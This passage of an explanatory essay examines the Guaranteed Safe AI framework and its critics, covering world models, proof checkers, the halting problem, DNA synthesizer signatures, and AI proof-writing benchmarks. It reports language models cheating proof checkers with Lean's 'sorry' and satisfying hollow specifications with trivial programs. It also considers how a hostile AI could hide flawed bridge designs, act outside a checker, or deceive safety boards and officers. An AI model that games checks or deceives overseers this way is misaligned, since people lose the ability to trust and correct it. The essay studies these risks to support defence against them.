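Estimating from observation also relies on the future resembling the past. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would make estimates based on earlier driving inaccurate. For people, they propose requiring safety for every behavior in a stated set instead of using probabilities. For example, the set for a pedestrian might include walking in any direction at up to 2 metres per second.

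ARIA, the British agency that commissioned the study of guarantee processors, funds research on this framework through its Safeguarded AI programme. Part of the money goes to a modelling language that can express both probabilities and plain ignorance, such as "below 50 degrees, but we don't know how far below", according to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2025 post by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework. In the comments, Zac Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware". Another commenter found that unfair less than a year after the framework paper, and said the projects funded by ARIA and others should serve as tests. That commenter agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet, but said several researchers had chosen to do conceptual work first while waiting for AI to get better at formal mathematics.

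### Is the world too complicated to bound?

Dickson argues that the threats people fear most are too complex to model. His main example is a DNA sequence that might encode a dangerous virus. He thinks the only way to predict precisely what a new virus does is to simulate it for years in a complete human body, which has 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

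Ammann replies that safety doesn't require a precise prediction. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. Each check would involve a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. If a virus has 30 proteins and human cells have 3,000 kinds of surface protein, that is 90,000 small simulations instead of a single impossible one. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which she accepts as a consequence of over-approximation.

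Ammann's proposal is a good answer to the claim that one has to simulate the whole body, but it is less convincing as a guarantee. The check must never miss a way into the cell, and a check of bare proteins could miss influenza, which attaches to sugars on the cell's surface. A sequence can also do harm without entering a human cell, for instance by making a crop disease worse. Ammann herself says that this is too hard for current capabilities. But biologists could at least find and correct the kind of mistakes her proposal contains, which is much harder with a black-box prediction that a sequence is "probably fine".

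Dickson's second objection is that even a perfect model needs data about the starting conditions. He cites a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes. Ammann answers that only exact predictions need exact starting data. In the car example, if the speedometer may be wrong by 1 metre per second, the engineer assumes a speed of 21 metres per second instead of 20, and the stopping distance rises from 40 to 44 metres. The car still stops before the wall at 45 metres, even though nobody knows its exact speed.

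A brake removes uncertainty because every car ends up stationary, but in other systems uncertainty grows. If we know another car's exact position and speed, but its acceleration only to within 0.5 metres per second squared, its position is uncertain by 25 centimetres after a second, 25 metres after ten seconds and 900 metres after a minute. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences grow exponentially. Ammann accepts that the framework suits fields that science understands well and that aren't dominated by chaos.

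This growth is also the best support for Dickson's claim that guarantees will hold only for short periods. Ammann replies that a short guarantee can be enough if it is renewed. In one design she describes, the advanced controller only has to keep the system in a state from which a simple backup controller can still rescue it. The car's guard similarly checks that full braking would still work a moment from now, so the car remains safe for as long as the guard runs. The method needs a safe fallback like the car's brakes, which isn't always available. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and nobody can take back a message that a stranger has already read.

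Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to the complexity objection. They argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would need a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. I don't think this follows, at least for the models a guarantee needs. The AI needs an accurate model only of the things involved in one plan that works, while a guard needs bounds that hold for every plan.

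### Does a world model only move the problem?

Hatfield-Dodds objects that a proof only moves the problem into the world model. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he would rather people spent the time asking directly which threats matter and why. Ammann replies that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that this method makes them explicit so others can inspect them.

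Both points are right, and which one matters more depends on the assumption. Moving the problem helps when the new problem is easier. An engineer can measure a car's braking on a wet road in an afternoon, but nobody can tell how a neural network will drive by reading its billions of weights. Moving the problem helps much less when the world model has to describe which advice harms people, because that question is as hard as the original one. This is why Ammann doesn't think the framework is a promising way to build safe chatbots.

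How much a proof about a DNA synthesis machine must cover depends heavily on the specification. Hatfield-Dodds took Tegmark and Omohundro to be asking for a proof that a sequence is safe for humans, and said this would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied in the comments under Ammann's post that they instead wanted a biosafety board to approve a list of sequences and the machine to refuse all others. Checking a sequence against a list requires no biology, so the proof only has to cover the machine. The board would have to judge which sequences are safe, including whether someone could join several approved pieces into a dangerous one, and research on new sequences would have to wait for its approval.

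### A designer who wants the bridge to fall

Omohundro's favourite example of a dependable simplified model comes from bridge engineering. Engineers use equations, tables of material properties and detailed design rules, and the bridges they build often stand for a century. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25 percent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. Omohundro proposes writing the design rules in a formal language, so that even an untrusted AI could design a bridge and prove that the design follows them.

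A commenter under Dickson's essay replied that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. The commenter expected it would be easy to design a bridge that met modern rules and still collapsed. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State shows that a bridge can meet its design requirements and collapse even when nobody intends it. Its designers had allowed for strong winds pushing steadily against it, but in 1940 a moderate wind made the deck twist until it broke.

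Suppose one in 10,000 designs that satisfy the rules has a hidden flaw. An honest engineer who doesn't know about the flaw will almost certainly avoid it, but a hostile designer who can search a million compliant designs will find about 100 flawed ones to choose from. Both can give the same proof that their design obeys the rules. We can therefore learn very little about hostile designs from a failure rate measured on honest ones.

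Omohundro agrees that today's engineering practice wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries. He wants proofs that cover every action available to a specified class of attackers. A computer could find such proofs by dividing the possible actions into regions and eliminating each region it can show to be safe. That would answer the objection if the model included every way a bridge can fail. But a model from 1935 would have left out the twisting that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, so the search would have wrongly classified the bridge as safe.

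Ammann's post addresses a related worry, that an AI could hide something harmful in a solution that passes every check. She would require a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then either give that answer or decline. The post doesn't discuss bridges, but its answer applies to them too. Many different bridges can cross the same river, so the task would have to be narrower, such as finding the lightest design that satisfies the rules using a fixed catalogue of parts. A hostile designer would then have no choice of design, but the lightest permitted bridge would also have the least spare strength to withstand anything the rules leave out.

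Her fallback is to limit how much choice the AI has. Suppose a random process outside the AI's control picks eight compliant designs, and the AI may choose only among those. If one in 10,000 compliant designs is flawed, the chance that any of the eight is flawed is at most 0.08 percent, however clever the AI is. But the AI's skill is also much less useful, since it can only pick the best of the eight.

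### Wider bounds and slower cars

Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can avoid being vacuous. This is too strong for cars and aircraft, since the ACAS X proof ruled out real collisions and revealed situations worth correcting. He also objects, more convincingly, that supporters tend to describe well-understood, closed systems when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI when arguing that they are necessary. Ammann's list of suitable uses includes power grids, supply chains and verified software. These matter a great deal for limiting the damage an AI could do, but they leave out much of what people want from a general assistant.

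The difficulty comes from the trade-off that slowed the drone, which applies to every bound. Suppose the car's camera sees 45 metres ahead, and measurements over many days show how often the road provides a given amount of grip. The percentages here are invented, but the speeds follow from the braking formula.

| Assumed braking, at least | Days on which this is true | Highest speed the proof allows |
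|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² | 50% | 25 m/s |
| 5 m/s² | 90% | 21 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 99% | 16 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 99.99% | 9.5 m/s |

No row is best for every purpose. An ambulance and a school bus might reasonably choose different ones.

More information improves the trade-off. A car that measures the road's grip can drive at 21 metres per second on dry days and slow down when it rains. Ammann recommends a *runtime monitor*, which compares what happens with what the model predicts and switches to a more cautious controller if they disagree. She mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation has no proven error bound, but a monitor could detect when the real ball behaves differently. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if we really had a guarantee.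 That seems wrong for a guarantee that depends on assumptions, since the monitor checks whether they still hold. However, the monitor has to detect the problem in time. A car travelling at 20 metres per second will still hit a wall 45 metres away if it finds out that the road is wet only when it starts braking.

The percentages in the table also assume that nobody makes the road slippery on purpose. If someone who wants the car to crash pours oil in front of the wall, the 99 percent figure no longer holds. The engineer has to work out how slippery an attacker could make the road. If the car could even then brake at 0.5 metres per second squared, it may travel at up to 6.7 metres per second, about as fast as a person can run for a few minutes.

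## Can an AI's actions be checked without predicting the AI?

The guard that made the car brake needed a model of the tyres and the road, but not of the driver. Tegmark and Omohundro want to control untrusted AI systems the same way. The AI would have to attach a proof of compliance to every program, design or action it proposes. It could write the proof itself, but a small trusted checker, which it could not write, would reject anything without a valid proof.

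An AI's actions can sometimes be checked without predicting the AI, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Suppose someone asks an AI for two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, and it answers 83 and 97. Multiplying them by hand takes about a minute and confirms the answer, whether the AI was honest, hostile or guessing.

Suppose the AI writes a program for the pump that fills a town's water tank. The tank overflows at 4 metres, so the specification is that the level never goes above 4. The program checks the level once a minute and runs the pump for the next minute only if the level is below 3.5 metres. In the world model, the pump raises the level by at most 0.1 metres a minute and nothing else raises it. If the level is below 3.5 metres, it is below 3.6 a minute later. If it is 3.5 or more, the pump stays off and the level doesn't rise. A tank that starts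 below 3.6 metres therefore stays below 3.6. Checking this proof requires the program and the world model, but no information about the AI's reasoning or goals.

A program that never starts the pump also satisfies this specification, but the town then runs out of water. To rule that out, people have to add a minimum water level and an assumption about how fast the town uses water. People still have to get the specification right, and the first attempt was wrong even for a water tank.

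Today's models already try to get around proof checkers. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested language models on writing programs together with proofs, and screened the answers for cheating strategies they had seen in their experiments. For example, a model can write "sorry", which the proof language Lean accepts in place of a missing proof so that users can work on the rest. A checker used on a hostile AI has to reject every such exemption, which is feasible because there are few of them.

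The check also only constrains actions that pass through it. A commenter on Dickson's essay said that a hostile AI could build its own machines somewhere hidden, and Omohundro agreed that this problem is "potentially huge".

### Does the halting problem rule this out?

Critics often object that Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a program H could do this, someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite, running forever if H outputs "it stops" and stopping if H outputs "it runs forever". Either output is wrong, so H can't exist. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every property of programs' behavior that some programs have and others lack. "Never opens the valve" is such a property, so no program can correctly sort all programs into those that might open the valve and those that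 never do.

The checker only has to decide whether a given proof is valid, by going through its finite list of steps. It refuses any program without a valid proof, and Rice's theorem implies that some programs that never open the valve have no such proof, whatever axioms the checker uses. Omohundro answers that nobody needs to verify every possible program, because engineers can design systems whose safety can be proved.

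A checker that accepts only programs proven to stop may reject some that would stop. For example, one program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. It has stopped for every number anyone has tried, but nobody has proved that it always will, so the checker would reject it. If the programmer adds a counter that halts it after 1,000 steps, proving that it stops is easy. The result is still the same for every starting number below a billion, because none of them needs more than 986 steps. Omohundro likewise recommends a time limit for any search of unpredictable length, with a safe fallback if the search hasn't finished.

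Other refusals have more serious consequences. Omohundro wrote that an AI should not act in a dangerous setting unless it can prove its actions safe. One commenter replied that demanding such proofs for every potentially dangerous use of AI would be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even after a massive effort to improve verification. Omohundro's rule is reasonable for a dam gate, which can usually stay shut. It is less convincing in an emergency room, where refusing a treatment for lack of a proof may kill the patient.

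### What a trusted system has to leave out

A newer theorem seems to threaten the whole idea of a checker. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, proved that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. Their definitions are strict:

- An *accurate* system never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
- People *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
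- A *human-level* system has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Let A be a system that judges whether programs always stop. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that takes as input a program P and a record of A's working. If the record is genuine and shows A concluding that P always stops, G runs P on the same input G received and returns a different output from P's. Otherwise G stops at once.

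If A is accurate, G always stops, because it runs only programs that A has approved. Anyone who assumes A is accurate can prove this in a few lines. But an accurate A can never approve G. If a record of A approving G existed, someone could run G on itself with that record, and G would have to return an output different from its own, which is impossible.

The same argument applies to whether a program ever enters any state on a list of harmful states, provided that A always stops and never enters those states. It also holds if A's answers only have to be within 0.25 of the true probabilities. In that case, there is a program that provably stops at least 99 percent of the time but that A never gives a verdict on.

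A proof checker is meant to be accurate and trusted, so by this theorem it can't also be human-level. It doesn't need to be, because it is allowed to refuse. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their result concerns the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The programs in their proofs all refer to the system that evaluates them.

The nearest practical case is probably a launcher, a program that runs anything the checker has approved. Proving the launcher harmless means proving that everything the checker approves is harmless. Gödel's work implies that this can't be proved from the checker's own axioms if they are consistent and of the usual strength. People can decide to trust the launcher, as they trust the checker. They can also add an axiom saying that the checker is reliable, but this creates a new checker, and a launcher for that one raises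 the same problem. Either option is a small burden for one launcher, but a larger one for an AI that keeps proposing new versions of the checker.

Young reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification", in which a system checks the meaning of its own output, are NP-complete. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. But every "yes" answer to such a problem has a certificate that is quick to check. If the question is whether an output obeys the rules, this suits the proposal, because the AI searches for the certificate and the checker only has to verify it. If the question is instead whether the output breaks a rule, every violation has a short certificate, but a proof that there are no violations may be enormously long.

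### What a DNA synthesizer's proof covers

In Omohundro's plan for DNA synthesizers, the biosafety board signs each sequence it approves, and the machine prints nothing else. The signature is a number calculated from the sequence with the board's secret key, and changing a single letter of the sequence makes it invalid. The argument for safety then has two steps:

printed ⇒ signed, and signed ⇒ harmless.

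A proof about the machine can establish the first step, as long as the machine's tamper sensors work and nobody steals the key. The second step is a claim about viruses, cells and immune systems, so the machine's design is irrelevant to it. If the board signs a dangerous sequence by mistake, a machine that works perfectly will still print it.

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro had promised more, writing that AI systems for biochemical design would produce only designs provably safe for humans. That requires the second step as well. In August 2024 Omohundro said he saw the need for provable technology "at a much simpler and lower level". He pointed out that anyone can buy a synthesis machine for a few thousand dollars with no control on what it prints, although the genome of smallpox is public. A signature rule would be a real improvement on that. Dickson's objection that nobody can model what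 a new virus does to a human body defeats the 2023 promise but does not apply to the signature rule.

Someone could in practice join approved pieces into a dangerous whole. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported making a live horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA that a company had synthesized for them. To prevent such assembly, the signature rule would have to cover everything a customer has printed before, including on other machines.

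The board would also be slow. If a laboratory wants to compare 10,000 variants of a protein and approving each one takes an hour, the review would take one person about five years of full-time work. A machine that prints everything except a list of known pathogens would avoid the delay, and its makers could prove that it never prints anything on the list. But the list can't include pathogens that nobody has thought of yet, which are the ones people fear most from a capable AI.

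To make the board's mistakes survivable, Ammann suggests storing an antibody against every printable protein that might help a virus enter human cells, and refusing to print any such protein for which no antibody exists. This relies less on the board's judgement, but whether the antibodies work is again a question about biology.

### A fault in somebody else's database

The same gap appears when only software is involved. A commenter on Dickson's essay, who described himself as a great proponent of proof-carrying code, wrote that a program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, and that better techniques might soon allow a proof of its complete behavior. But he asked how anyone could prove that the program never sends a series of innocent requests that triggers an unknown bug in an old MySQL database somewhere on the internet.

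Suppose a hospital's database numbers its records with 16 bits, which allows 65,536 numbers. When the numbers run out, they start again from 0, and each new record overwrites the oldest one. An AI writes a program that stores one record per visit. The AI proves that every request the program makes is correctly formed and that the program never asks the database to delete anything. The proof is valid, but at 200 visits a day, the program starts destroying patients' records after about eleven months.

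To prove that a program is secure, a checker must consider every input to code it already has, but to prove that the program won't harm other systems, it must consider code that nobody has given it. One could forbid the program any contact with other systems, but then it couldn't store records. One could instead give the checker the database's code, but anyone with that code can look for the numbering fault and repair it, which protects the records from every program, not just this one.

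This is close to what Omohundro wants. In the same discussion he said his focus was on making infrastructure safe against AI attacks, so the proof would be about the database instead of the AI. Another commenter was close to endorsing the view that Guaranteed Safe AI "isn't about AI at all" and concerns systems coded by extremely powerful developers, who happen to be AIs. I think this is the most defensible version of the program, but someone would have to replace or verify a great many old systems. Until then, an AI whose every action carries a valid proof can still do damage through the systems that haven't been replaced or verified.

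### When the fault is in a person

With persuasion, the vulnerable system is a human mind, which nobody can verify or repair. The message "The house will be empty until Sunday" is useful to a neighbour who waters the plants but dangerous if sent to a burglar. A rule based only on the message's content has to allow it in both cases or forbid it in both.

Young's argument that no specification of harm can be complete covers cases like this. It assumes that harm depends on facts outside whatever the rule examines. A rule that also checks who receives the message handles the burglar correctly, but fails if the neighbour's brother is a burglar. The argument doesn't apply to "the tank never overflows", because a gauge can measure everything that matters.

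Dickson made a similar point about misinformation. A developer can't tell which minds to model, because the reader of a chatbot's answer may post it anywhere. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. Under Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, a commenter asked whether people's property is still secure if an AI persuades them to abandon their goals with a convincing but wrong argument. To rule this out, the specification would have to define which ways of changing someone's mind are legitimate, and philosophers don't agree on a definition.

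One of Ammann's critics asked how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a model that covers everything a person might do. A crude one simply assumes that a person who has read a message may do anything a person can physically do. Under that assumption no message is provably safe, so a guarantee requires limiting what the person is able to do. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, and therefore don't want small groups to have the power to cause a catastrophe.

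Suppose a dangerous laboratory opens only when three of five officers sign. If an AI has a 10 percent chance of deceiving each officer, independently of the others, it has about a 0.9 percent chance of getting at least three signatures. But officers with the same training may fall for the same argument. If one argument deceives either all of them or none, the chance stays at 10 percent. A proof about the door covers how many signatures it needs, but not why the officers signed. The biosafety board has the same weakness, because an AI that can't forge its signature can still write it a misleading safety report.

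### How well AI systems write proofs

The proposal also needs AI systems that can find the proofs. Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would not greatly help people use formal verification against serious AI threats until superintelligence, if ever. Omohundro replied that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026.

Bursuc and colleagues, including Tegmark, report fast progress. In their vericoding test, each model had five tries on most tasks and saw the checker's error messages between attempts.

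| Test | What the AI has to do | Earlier score | Score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F | Prove competition mathematics problems | 50% (mid-2024) | 99.6% |
| PutnamBench | Prove problems from a US undergraduate competition | not given | over 50% |
| DafnyBench | Restore missing proof hints in existing programs | 68% | 89% for the best model, 96% for all models combined |
| Vericoding, Dafny | Write a program and its proof | new test | 82% |
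| Vericoding, Rust | The same | new test | 44% |
| Vericoding, Lean | The same | new test | 27% |

Seed-Prover, a system from the Chinese company ByteDance, achieved the two mathematics scores. With a companion program for geometry, it also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The vericoding scores come from general-purpose models without special training. They scored highest with Dafny, partly because Dafny fills in many proof steps automatically.

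The best single model's score on DafnyBench rose from 68 to 89 percent within a year. Bursuc and colleagues describe a rise to 96 percent, but *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that reports the same evaluation, explains that this is the share of tasks that at least one of the models solved. The higher figure is still a fair measure of what is possible, because running several models takes only more computing time and the checker picks out the valid proofs.

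Newer models would probably score higher on all of these tests. Most of the vericoding tasks require only a single function, which is much smaller than the 8,700-line core of the seL4 operating system. Anyone who required Lean proofs in 2025 would have had to reject the AI's work on 73 percent of the tasks.

Omohundro's optimism about proof-writing has held up well. Dickson's forecast is harder to judge, because he thought AI would probably help with proving and expected the difficulty to be in modeling and specification. For software, where the program itself is what gets modeled, AI has helped substantially without being superintelligent. This matters for AI safety because cyberattacks are among the threats people fear from AI.

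### Whether better proof-writing helps with the rest

The vericoding test supplied the specifications, so it left out the part Dickson thought hardest, which was writing them. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the specifications that AI had translated between languages and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. Some had lost a condition in translation, and others were missing one that the human author had left out. For example, a specification for sorting might require only that the output be in increasing order. A short proof would show that a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

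An honest programmer would never write that program, but nothing would stop a model that has only the formal specification from producing it. If programs that return empty lists are the easiest to prove correct, a better prover will find them sooner. Stronger proof-writing therefore makes gaps in specifications more dangerous unless people also write better specifications.

The record of cryptography suggests that formal definitions of safety are hard to write, even for specialists. A commenter with experience in provable security said that cryptographers regularly prove a design secure and later find an error in the proof or in its definition of security. Machine checking removes most errors in proofs but doesn't fix a bad definition. He added that cryptographers had spent decades refining such definitions for concepts that seemed much simpler than the safety of an AI.

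Ammann expects AI to help here too, by suggesting parts of a model and showing people surprising cases that their specification allows. This should work well for the sorting program, since anyone who sees the empty list will notice what is missing. It would help less with a new virus, because nobody could tell whether the virus was harmful without doing experiments.

Dickson's example of the Mars rover Perseverance gives an idea of how much risk software verification can remove. Engineers formally verified that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, and the rover landed safely in 2021. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis faulty software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. If the causes don't overlap, perfect software would have lowered the failure rate from about 50 percent to 40.
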